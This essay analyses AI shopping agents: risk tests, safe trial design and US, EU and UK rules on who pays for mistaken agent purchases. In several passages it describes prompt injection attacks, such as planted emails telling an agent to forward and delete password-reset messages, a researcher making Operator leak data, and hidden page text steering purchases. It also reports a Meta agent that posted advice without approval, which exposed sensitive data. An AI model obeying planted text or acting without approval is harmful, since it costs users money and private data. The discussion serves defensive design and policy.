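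Even giving advice can have serious consequences. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reported that an agent at Meta posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice and accidentally gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said there was no evidence that anyone had looked at the data.

Two simple tests help to identify a use that is riskier than it looks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

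- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that could send the data to an attacker

An agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out can be made to leak that data by a planted instruction. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this attack. Willison doubts that filters are enough, because a product that catches 95% of attacks still lets one in 20 through.

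Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's warning. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval. Meta's rule fits shopping better than Willison's because [C] covers any change, including a purchase, not just data theft. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web [A] and has the private information it needs to make bookings [B]. Meta would therefore have a person confirm every action, such as paying a deposit.

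Two agents might each spend $15 on coffee. The first reorders the same bag from a known shop, using a payment token that works only there and only up to $15. The second uses a saved card and can also read and send the user's email.

| | Reorder on a capped token | Purchase by an agent with email |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | None, if it reuses the old item code | Product pages, and email from anyone |
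| Private data and sensitive systems | A token worth $15 at one shop | The saved card and the whole inbox |
| Outside actions | One order to the user's home | Orders and emails to anyone |
| Largest likely loss | $15 | Money or private data from several accounts |

Access to email alone can create all three conditions Willison warns about. A stranger can send the agent instructions, the inbox is full of private messages, and the agent can forward them. Willison's example is an email that asks the agent to forward password reset messages and then delete them. An attacker who gets those messages could take over the user's other accounts, perhaps including shopping accounts with saved cards.

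Suppose two shopping agents each get 2% of $15 orders wrong, and the user never gets a refund. Each agent loses the user an average of 30 cents an order. Now suppose the second agent also reads the user's email, and on each order has a one in 10,000 chance of acting on a fraudulent message that costs the user $5,000. That adds an average of 50 cents an order, so most of the second agent's average loss comes from fraudulent email. A trial of 3,000 orders would probably not include one of these losses.

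Old logins can also make a low-stakes task riskier. Willison (2025) reported that in February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got the Operator agent to leak private data from a site where the user was still logged in. When Operator launched, Willison had advised users to start a fresh session for each task, enter payment details only at the checkout and wipe the session right after.

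This advice suggests that developers can answer the objection by limiting what an agent can reach until the task really is low-stakes. With a $15 token and no private data, an agent could even try unfamiliar shops, because a dishonest page could waste only $15. The token might still count as a sensitive system under a strict reading of Meta's rule, but the rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of an attack, which don't include losing $15.

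Passing either test doesn't make an agent reliable. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may confirm a warning blindly. So asking for approval makes an agent with all three properties supervised, but not low-stakes. The gym booking also shows that an agent can do harm without planted instructions.

### What an uneventful trial can't show

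A second objection is that attackers may ignore an agent until it has access to enough money to be worth their time. A trial with $15 orders could then go perfectly without testing whether the agent can resist an attack.

Suppose a developer thinks its agent is equally likely to be strong, falling for 0.1% of attacks, or weak, falling for 10%. If no attacker appears during the trial, both kinds of agent will have a clean record, so the odds are still even. Suppose instead that hired testers attack the agent 50 times and fail each time. A weak agent would resist all 50 attacks only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), and a strong one about 95% of the time. The developer can then be more than 99% confident that the agent is strong, at least against attacks like those.

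The developer shouldn't wait for criminals to expose the agent's weaknesses. It can plant hostile text on its own test pages while users make small purchases, such as coffee, with the agent. The spending cap has to stay even if every test attack fails, because testers may miss what a determined criminal would find.

Rehberger adds that a period without incidents can make developers careless. His essay, quoted by Willison (2025) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that organisations which get away with breaking safety rules gradually come to see this as normal. People have partly blamed such a culture for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger thinks AI companies are doing the same when they let unreliable models take important actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last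 time".

This is a problem for the usefulness-first argument, which relies on developers learning from early use what needs hardening. If the early months go well, they may conclude that nothing needs hardening. By then the product may also have customers who dislike interruptions and managers who want it to grow.

Developers don't always become complacent, though. OpenAI paused its long-running model when limited use revealed problems. Reacting to a visible failure is probably easier than staying careful without one, so a developer should decide before the trial which protections it will add and when. A date or a number of users is a better trigger for adding them than the first serious loss.

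### Habits and early designs

Users can also become too trusting. Someone whose agent has bought cat food correctly 50 times may let it book a flight, although the two tasks have little in common. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without manual approval about twice as often as beginners did, so shoppers could plausibly come to check their agents less too.

The developer can slow the expansion of an agent's permissions by tying each one to one shop and one kind of product. Fifty good cat food orders would then earn the agent more freedom to buy cat food, but buying flights would need a separate decision. Steinberger also raised the idea of agents gaining privileges as they earn trust in a talk, but did not present it as a finished solution. Separate permissions won't protect a user who switches them all on at once, so the developer should also hold back the risky ones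 until it has tested them.

Early design choices can last even longer than habits. At first, OpenClaw's only protection against strangers controlling its public chat bot was a sentence telling the agent to listen only to its creator, according to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*. The same critic says the agent loaded add-ons without checking who had made them, and argues in *OpenClaw Threat* that flaws built into the architecture will persist for a while.

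Other companies have shown that some protection can come later. NVIDIA's *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization* describes the company's NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw that runs agents inside a sandbox. It is harder to change what users are already used to. Sophos noted that OpenClaw's own sandbox for the agent's actions was opt-in, and the maintainers had already found that users complain when restrictions get tighter. Few people complain when an app becomes more permissive, so it is easier to start with strict limits and relax them.

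### People who never agreed to the trial

A user can accept the risk of getting the wrong coffee, but can't accept risks on other people's behalf. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no say in whether somebody else used an OpenClaw agent. An agent that reads email also sees messages from people who never agreed to share them with it.

A task is low-stakes only if its failures do little harm to everyone they affect, including people who never agreed to deal with an agent. This is much less of a concern for a coffee order than for tasks involving waiting lists or other people's messages. Human customers also make careless mistakes without asking the shop's permission, and a shop that has joined a checkout scheme for agents has at least agreed to deal with them and can set its own limits. But if an agent's mistake with a waiting list makes someone else miss a class, a refund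 can't give them back the class.

### Conditions for learning first

The usefulness-first argument works for buying agents if the developer meets five conditions before the first real purchase:

1. **Total loss.** Code outside the model caps what the agent can spend in total, and not only on each order.
2. **Access.** The agent has no email, old logins or saved cards, and can't get them by installing an add-on.
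3. **Reversibility.** The user can return the goods, or the developer refunds the loss.
4. **Detection.** The developer checks a sample of orders after delivery and attacks the agent itself.
5. **Other people.** The agent deals only with shops that accept agents, and its mistakes don't take anything from bystanders that money can't replace.

The coffee reorder can meet all five conditions. The developer can then release the agent without first solving prompt injection, learn from real orders whether people want it to compare prices, switch brands or watch for sales, and harden whichever of these features they use.

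The agent with email access clearly fails the second condition and probably the fifth. Its developer should harden it before release or remove the access. The same applies to an agent that can send bank transfers, because a trial can't make those reversible. Some of the most useful agents will fall into this group, because people value them for the access that makes them risky. Their developers can still learn from tests with fake inboxes and play money, though they will learn less about what real people want.

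## Who pays today when an agent's purchase goes wrong?

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user or the shop usually pays, and the company that runs the agent rarely has to. US law protects people well against thieves (type A) but does little for someone whose own agent misread a request (types C and D). It is least clear who pays for purchases caused by planted text (type B). A credit card gives the user more grounds to dispute a charge than a debit card does. EU and UK law leads to similar results.

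No court appears to have decided a case about an AI agent's purchase. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says that clear precedents may not exist yet. Lawyers therefore have to judge these purchases by rules written for thieves, relatives and employees.

### Debit cards: the borrowed card rule

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. The Act and its detailed rules, Regulation E, limit what a consumer can lose to an unauthorised transfer, so most disputes depend on what "unauthorised" means.

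The definition in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, covers a transfer that someone other than the consumer makes "without actual authority to initiate the transfer" and that brings the consumer no benefit. On first reading, this appears to protect the user who asked for a vegetable lasagne and got minced beef, because the agent had no authority to buy beef.

But the definition has an exception for anyone who "was furnished the access device to the consumer's account by the consumer". The exception applies until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account". A user who saves a debit card with an agent provider has probably furnished an access device.

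Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker use their card is fully liable for payments that go beyond what the consumer allowed. An agent that ignores its instructions looks much like a person who exceeds that permission.

Arguing that the exception applies only to a "person", and that software isn't one, probably doesn't help the user. Regulation E does define a person as a human or an organisation. But if the agent provider made the payment, it is an organisation to which the user gave the card, and if the software is only a tool, the user made the payment.

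Payment tokens give the user a better argument. In ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues the token after the user approves the purchase, so the user never handles it. A lawyer could argue that the user therefore furnished nothing. The bank would reply that the user added the card behind the token for this purpose. The bank's argument seems stronger, but it is untested.

Legal commentators lean the same way, with different degrees of confidence. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by Goodwin, a law firm that represents many payment companies, calls the question between users and their banks "largely settled" in the banks' favour. FBT Gibbons' *The payment infrastructure layer* says more cautiously that if an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, the payment "may not be unauthorized" because the user gave the agent access. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI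 Payments* (2026) also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association has an interest in that reading because its members are the banks that would otherwise pay, but the co-worker example supports the same reading.

If a transfer really is unauthorised, the consumer's maximum loss depends on how quickly they report it:

- $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that someone has lost or stolen the access device.
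- $500 if they take longer than that.
- No limit on transfers that happen more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first one, if an earlier report would have prevented them.

Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the bank can't charge the consumer for an unauthorized transfer unless it has first made certain disclosures. The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, which may be hard when the agent provider holds the only full record of what the user asked for.

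Regulation E also lets a consumer dispute a payment for the wrong amount. If the shop agreed to $94 and took $134, the bank has to investigate. But if the agent ordered beef the consumer didn't want and the shop correctly charged $88 for the basket, the bank has no error to fix.

### Credit cards: two ways to object

Under the Truth in Lending Act and its detailed rules, Regulation Z, a credit cardholder can argue that the use of the card was unauthorised, or accept that it was authorised and dispute the goods.

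The first argument works only if whoever used the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Actual authority is what the user told the agent it could do. Implied authority covers whatever the job reasonably requires, such as paying a delivery fee. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's behaviour would lead the shop to believe. A shop that receives a valid token and a normal grocery order has no reason to suspect that the household is vegetarian, so the agent may have had apparent authority to buy beef even though the user had ruled it out.

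Courts have taken this approach when one person lends a card to another. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the whole amount was authorised because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A private instruction to an agent to stay under $60 could easily fail to limit the user's liability in the same way, so a limit that the payment system enforces is much safer.

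Users can also create apparent authority by not checking their card statements. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an employee obtained cards by fraud and ran up charges for more than a year. A federal appeals court decided that the employer's failure to check the statements could make the later charges count as authorised. The ruling matters for agents because a small monthly charge is easy to miss.

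The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. Under the official commentary, the cardholder owes nothing for online purchases made with only a stolen card number, because the thief never presented the card.

The second argument is that the purchase was a billing error. Regulation Z lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods "not accepted by the consumer or the consumer's designee", or not delivered as agreed. The cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

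Goodwin thinks this leaves the user more room to back out of an agent's purchase. In practice it does, because a dissatisfied user has a reason to give on the form, but the law seems to allow little room. The official commentary's examples include goods that the consumer refused because they didn't comply with the contract, and goods different from those agreed. The beef complied with the contract, because the agent ordered beef. If the agent also counts as the user's "designee", it might even be able to accept goods on the user's behalf, though that would be a strained reading for software that never sees the parcel.

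The argument is much stronger when the shop is at fault. If the agent ordered lentils and the shop sent beef, the user can dispute the charge as if they had placed the order themselves.

### Is the user's contract with the shop still valid?

Even if the issuer reverses a payment, the purchase isn't necessarily cancelled. In theory, a shop that loses a chargeback could still sue the user for the price, so who pays also depends on whether the user had a contract with the shop.

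The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Under the act, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An AI agent that orders from an automated checkout fits this definition, although the drafters had simpler software in mind in 1999. So the user can't escape the contract just because no human read the order.

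The Act does have a rule for errors. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* notes that it applies when an individual makes an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. Suppose a shopper types 11 jars of sauce instead of one, and the shop's checkout gives no chance to correct the order. The shopper can cancel if they tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the jars and haven't used any of them.

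If the user's own AI agent orders 11 jars, the rule probably doesn't apply, because the agent made the error, not the individual. A user who approved the basket on a confirmation screen also had a chance to correct it. The user would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, under which one side's error rarely cancels a contract unless the other side knew or should have known about it. A grocer should suspect a mistake if someone orders 600 kilos of spinach to a flat, but would have no reason to suspect one in an order for a pack of minced beef.

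### The four types of loss under US law

The table shows who probably bears each loss under federal law, before any help from the shop or the card network.

| Loss | Debit card | Credit card | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a thief uses stolen credentials | The bank, apart from $50 or $500 if the user reports it in time | The issuer, apart from $50 at most | Whether giving an agent access to many accounts weakens the user's claim |
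| B: planted text makes the agent buy | Probably the user | Unclear | Whether a manipulated agent still acts with the user's authority |
| C: the agent misreads a clear instruction | The user | Probably the user | Whether goods that match the agent's order can fail to be "as agreed" |
| D: the instruction was ambiguous | The user | The user | How much an agent may decide when the user didn't specify |

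For type A, a bank that refunds the user may be able to pass the loss on to the shop. If a thief breaks into the user's agent account, the law doesn't treat the user as having given the thief the card, because the user gave it to the agent provider.

Type B is harder because the attacker never gets the card. On a debit card, Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if somebody obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud. That would help a user if their agent typed the card number into a fake checkout and a thief then used it elsewhere. The rule fits less well if planted text makes the agent buy a $40 bottle of olive oil from a real shop, because the user had already let the agent use the card. The oil also arrives, so the bank could say that the user received a benefit.

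A credit card user has a stronger argument if the seller planted the text. Apparent authority protects a seller who reasonably believes the agent is doing what its user wants. A seller who hid an instruction on the page to make agents buy olive oil can't reasonably believe that. But if somebody else planted the text in a product review, the seller may be innocent, and the user's argument is much weaker.

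Type D cases will often depend on details that nobody thought to mention. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the user set, but the connection leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. That seems reasonable, but the user's dispute is with the agent provider, because the airline sold exactly the ticket the agent chose.

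Other ways of paying can leave the user with less protection. A bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure can generally hold its customer to a wire transfer, even an unauthorised one. Stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, can offer even less protection. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a system for agents to pay websites automatically. Its payments settle instantly, and it has no chargebacks. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower prices may choose such systems without the user realising what protection they have lost. Saving $1 this way on a $400 ticket is a bad trade if there is more than a one in 400 chance that the user will need to reverse the payment.

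### Visa's and Mastercard's rules

The big card networks go beyond the minimum set by federal law by promising that cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised transactions, though that promise still depends on what counts as unauthorised. They also let cardholders dispute some debit card purchases.

Visa published its first rules for agents on April 18, 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. The most detailed account of the October edition comes from Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that fights chargebacks for shops. Under the October rules, a registered agent provider has to:

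- get the cardholder's consent, check their identity and put an expiry date on their instructions
- buy only within the criteria that the cardholder set
- use the token issued for the agent
- keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.

Another rule, 4.1.23.10, makes the cardholder responsible for anything the agent provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted in TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*).

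The user who received the beef is still responsible for the purchase, even though the provider broke Visa's rules by buying outside the user's criteria. Visa can remove a provider from its programme, which may make providers more careful, but that doesn't refund the user.

The responsibility rule is also weaker than it sounds. Visa describes its rulebook as governing the financial institutions in its system, which don't include shoppers. TinyFish lists an acknowledgement of responsibility by the cardholder among the requirements, so the rule probably reaches users through the terms they accept when they set up an agent. Even so, the Truth in Lending Act limits liability for unauthorised use whatever the card agreement contains, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars consumers from waiving their rights under it. Visa's rule therefore shouldn't make a user pay for a thief's purchases. It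 mostly strengthens the bank's or shop's position on types C and D, where the user's position was already weak.

The October rules have no separate procedure for disputes about agents. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reported that Visa was developing one, partly because banks feared calls from customers who had asked for one product and got another. For now, the cardholder has to use the existing categories, none of which fits type C well. Visa's *Other Fraud*, for example, describes a category for online purchases that the cardholder "did not authorize or participate in".

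Mastercard has published even less about who pays. FBT Gibbons found in spring 2026 that Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* reports that Mastercard's May 2026 chargeback guide had no category for them either. Mastercard deals with agents through products such as its Agentic Tokens. If the beef was bought with a Mastercard, the bank handling the dispute has to work from general rules.

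### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express has come closest to solving the problem for users. On April 14, 2026, it announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this as a future benefit for US credit cards that American Express issues, with full terms to follow.

The protection would apply when a purchase "deviates from the Card Member-authenticated purchase intent". This intent is a record of the request that the user has confirmed and the agent has sent to American Express. The user must first try to return the goods, if possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused.

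This is meant for Type C. If the confirmed request was for a vegetable lasagne and the agent bought beef, the user should get the money back, even though the shop did nothing wrong. Type B could qualify too, because a $40 bottle of olive oil that nobody asked for also deviates from the request.

Type D mostly wouldn't be covered. American Express may refuse a claim if the request was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. That is understandable, since otherwise users could claim for anything they had changed their minds about. But people use agents largely for requests like these. A user who asks for the best blue trousers under $50 could probably claim if the agent bought a green pair or a $70 pair, but not if it bought a pair they found ugly.

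The protection also depends on when the user confirms the request. If the user confirms "vegetable lasagne for six, under $60" before the agent shops, the record will show that the beef was a mistake. If the user confirms the final basket without noticing the beef, the purchase matches the record and the user has no claim. The protection is therefore likely to be most useful for standing permissions, where the user never sees the basket. It has the same weakness as Google's mandates, because if the agent leaves "vegetable" out of the record, the record won't show the mistake.

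American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues many of its own cards and runs the network. Visa would need thousands of banks to agree. American Express hasn't explained whether it would pay for these errors itself or recover the money from shops or agent providers.

### What agent providers accept in their terms

OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet leave disputes to the shop and the card issuer. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI isn't the seller and doesn't decide or pay for refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it, though it may share its records of the purchase. The user's approval covers the shop, items, amount and delivery details shown on the screen. If any of these changes significantly before the purchase, the Wallet must get the user's approval again.

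This protects users against a basket that changes after they approve it, but it also makes a mistake they didn't notice harder to dispute. Once a user has scanned a fingerprint under a list that includes minced beef, OpenAI has a record that they agreed to buy it, even if the agent added it by mistake. About a third of the people in Yan's study approved extras they hadn't requested, so this could happen often.

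A user can still try to claim against the provider directly. Goodwin explains that payment law doesn't settle such a claim, so a court would apply general contract and agency principles to what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Almost nobody will go to court over a $40 mistake, so in practice the provider's terms decide most small losses.

Regulation E can also place duties on a company that doesn't hold the user's bank account, if it issues its own means of paying from that account without an agreement with the bank. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to check those provisions. They probably don't cover a wallet that uses tokens from the card networks, because the networks have agreements with the banks. An agent that connects to a bank account in some other way might be covered.

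US regulators have done little to fill these gaps. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments and showed no sign of planning any. The CFPB is reconsidering who may access a consumer's financial data as their representative, but FBT Gibbons notes that the outcome wouldn't settle who pays for a mistaken purchase. Chargeflow found in November that no government had passed a law on who is liable when an agent buys on its own, though the European Commission had just proposed rules on how users consent to such purchases.

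### How the EU and UK differ

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) governs both debit and credit card payments. The UK kept most of the same rules after leaving the EU. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank or card issuer. If it is unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss (£35 in the UK), or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

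Being refused a refund for gross negligence is a bigger risk for agent users than the US liability caps. Customers have a duty to keep their login details safe, so a bank might refuse to refund someone who gave an agent their online banking password. A payment token reduces this risk because the user doesn't share a banking password. In the US, Regulation E doesn't let banks increase a customer's liability because of carelessness.

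PSD2 doesn't help the vegetarian who received beef either, because they consented to pay that amount to that shop, regardless of what the order contained. PSD2 does give payers eight weeks to claim a refund for some payments that go through the seller, if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could help a user whose standing permission led to an unexpectedly high bill, but not one who was charged an ordinary amount for the wrong food.

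PSD2 also affects whether an agent can pay. It requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The authentication must be linked to the specific amount and recipient. These rules suit an agent that asks the user before each purchase. TinyFish reported that in July Visa announced live agent purchases at four European merchants, with more than 30 card issuers taking part and customers authenticating with passkeys.

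Standing permission is harder, because the user isn't there to provide the fingerprint. FBT Gibbons points out that agents also trigger banks' security checks, because they run in data centres and don't type or move a mouse like a person. The bank then asks for a code that the agent can't receive. Suresh, who leads work on agents at the payments company Worldpay, warns in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the European rules can stop such a purchase altogether.

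None of the exemptions from strong authentication was designed for a grocery agent. The exemption for small payments stops at €30. The one for repeated payments requires the same amount and recipient each time, so it doesn't cover an instruction like "up to €120 a week from either of two shops". A user could add both shops to a list of trusted recipients if their bank offers one. The bank or payment processor can also skip authentication for payments it considers low-risk. Banks have a reason to be careful with these exemptions, because a customer normally owes nothing for a thief's payment if their bank didn't require strong authentication.

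When an agent makes a mistake, European consumer law often helps the shopper more than payment law does. If an agent orders the wrong headphones, a European shopper has 14 days to cancel, while US shoppers have no similar general right. But the European right excludes perishable food, plane tickets and hotel bookings for fixed dates, and booking the wrong flight or hotel is among the most expensive mistakes an agent could make.

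The UK adds two protections that depend on how the user pays. Credit card issuers share responsibility for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This could help with type B, if a seller lied to the agent about a product, but not with type C. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most victims of bank transfer fraud, up to £85,000. That scheme was written for people deceived by criminals, and it is not yet clear whether it covers a user whose agent was deceived instead.

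### Why a shop may pay for an error it didn't make

No public figures show who has borne the losses from agents' purchases so far. The rules and the companies' incentives suggest this pattern:

| What the cardholder claims | Who usually pays | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't authorise this", and the agent used a verified token | The card issuer | Evidence that the cardholder did authorise it |
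| "I didn't authorise this", and the agent typed in card details | The shop | Authentication by the cardholder, which the agent often can't complete |
| "My agent bought the wrong thing" | The shop if it loses the dispute, otherwise the user | A record showing that the order matched the user's request |
| Nothing, because the user keeps the goods or doesn't notice | The user | A voluntary refund |

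A dispute over the same pack of beef could fall into any of these rows, because its category depends on what the cardholder tells the issuer. Someone who truthfully says that the agent misunderstood them has a weaker claim than someone who says they never made the purchase. Goodwin therefore expects some customers to describe simple regret as a delivery problem.

The issuer deals with the cardholder first and doesn't want to lose a customer over $88. Suresh says issuers tend to side with the cardholder when there is no record of what the user authorised. The chargeback then moves the cost to the shop. A chargeback can't take the money from the agent provider, because the provider never received the payment.

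The shop can contest the dispute, but it has poor evidence when an agent placed the order. It would normally point to the customer's device, location and browsing history. Chargeflow explains that with an agent, these details often come from the agent provider's servers instead. The best evidence is the user's conversation with the agent, which the shop doesn't have.

Contesting the dispute may not be worthwhile anyway. Suppose a formal dispute costs the shop a $20 fee, win or lose, and $15 of staff time to prepare the evidence. Fighting over Operator's $31.43 order of eggs would cost $35 even if the shop were certain to win, so it should refund the customer before the dispute becomes formal. An airline with a 60% chance of winning a dispute over a $400 non-refundable ticket would lose $35 plus 40% of $400, or $195 on average, which is much less than the full fare. Grocers will therefore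 absorb many small errors that they didn't make, while airlines will fight, and users will lose some of the largest sums.

Shops also have to keep their total number of disputes down. Visa's monitoring programme combines fraud reports and disputes in one ratio, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026). Chargeflow gives the usual limit as 1.5% of online Visa sales, for shops with at least 1,500 reports and disputes a month. A shop at exactly 1.5% would need about 100,000 such sales a month to reach 1,500, so most small shops fall outside the programme. Mastercard's programme starts at 100 chargebacks a month, which at the same rate means only about 6,700 payments.

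Agent orders could push a shop over the dispute limit even if its own service hasn't changed. In an example from Chargeflow, customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agent orders. If agents place 20% of orders, the overall dispute rate is 1.68%. The 6% is invented, and no public source gives a dispute rate for agent orders. Even so, a shop that fears penalties has another reason to refund quickly or to block agents.

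Large retailers can protect themselves with contracts that require the agent provider to cover these losses. Goodwin doubts that smaller merchants have the bargaining power to do the same. If an agent mistakenly buys beef from a neighbourhood grocer, the grocer will probably bear the loss.

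## Who should bear the loss?

The agent provider should usually pay when its agent ignores a clear instruction or follows malicious instructions planted in text it reads, because the provider can prevent those mistakes more cheaply than anyone else. The user should pay when the request left out something that only the user knew. Shops and banks should pay for their own failures, but not for the agent's. Most providers and banks now make the user bear these losses. Changing that would require a limit on what the provider owes for each purchase, because low-priced agents might not survive without one.

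### The $5,000 holiday

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a user asking an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's own agent quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised the spending, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

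If the user named the weekend, the flight booking was a plain misreading (type C). The hotel is probably a case of ambiguity (type D), because people disagree about what counts as near the beach. The bags don't fit either type well. The airline's agent got better terms for the airline by bargaining, without planting any instructions.

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, names five parties who could bear the loss: the user, the agent provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the company that made the payment. Payment law usually decides between the user and the bank, in the bank's favour, but no specific rule sets out when the provider must repay the user. Wagman's claim that no rule decides among the five parties today is therefore a little too strong.

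### Who wants whom to pay?

Banks want the user or the AI company to pay. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on November 24, 2026, treat anything an agent does with a customer's login as "initiated and authorized directly by you", according to Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that Citi's terms are similar and apply even if someone later leaks the login. Bill Demchak, who runs the bank PNC, argues that AI developers should be directly responsible for accidents because their products handle real money, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

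Banks have a reasonable case for making users bear losses that result from giving an agent their login, because a login can expose a whole account and the user can avoid that risk by giving the agent a restricted payment token instead. Making the user pay is harder to defend when the agent provider leaks the login, because the user can't secure the provider's servers. Federal law also limits how much of the loss a bank's terms can shift to customers. In December, California began examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

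Agent providers also want the user to bear the risk. Digital Royalty quotes OpenAI's Wallet terms, under which OpenAI "does not assume any liability" for purchases. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the brokerage Robinhood makes users accept all the risk of their agents' orders. But Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, with hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. It is fairer to make users bear a loss if they can cap it in advance.

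A New York enforcement attorney took the opposite view at a banking conference in November, saying AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would cover the wrong weekend but might not cover the hotel, because an agent that picks one reasonable reading of a vague request hasn't clearly exceeded its instructions.

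Others have asked for better evidence or more loyal agents without saying who should pay:

- Six banks called in September for a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment, as described in PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Bank of America and Capital One are among the banks behind these principles, according to Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*.
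- At Mastercard, Reiskind and colleagues ask whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay for an agent's mistake, but they don't choose.
- Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has worked with Stanford researchers on agents designed to be loyal to their users.

Merchants have good reason to want the agent provider to pay, and large retailers can write that into their contracts.

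### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do that is to put each loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if they did nothing wrong. Wagman suggests this test for agents.

If bargaining cost nothing, the initial rule on who bears the loss would matter less, because users and providers could agree to move the loss to whoever could prevent it. But consumers don't negotiate wallet terms with OpenAI, so the initial rule usually stays in place.

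In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. For most agent errors that is the provider, which can measure mistakes across millions of orders. Someone who has bought three plane tickets through an agent can't tell a 1% error rate from a 5% one.

Suppose an agent misreads the requested date in 1% of flight bookings and each mistake costs $1,800. The average loss is then $18 per booking. Having a second model compare the booking with the request might cost 5 cents and catch 90% of the mistakes, which would save $16.20. A user who spends half a minute checking, worth 25 cents, might catch two thirds and save $12. The user's check costs nearly seven times as much per dollar saved as the model's.

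These numbers are illustrative, but the provider probably has the advantage in practice too, because it can build the check once and run it on every booking. The user should still check the dates, because the provider's check leaves an average loss of $1.80, and half a minute of the user's time would save another $1.20. If the provider always refunded everything, users would have less reason to do this. A court or a payment scheme could therefore reduce the refund when the user was clearly careless, for example by ignoring a direct question about which weekend they meant.

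**An ambiguous instruction.** Either side might have had the easiest way to prevent the hotel mistake. The user could have added "within walking distance" in two seconds. But people can't foresee every way an agent might misunderstand them, and writing a request that covered everything would take longer than booking the holiday themselves.

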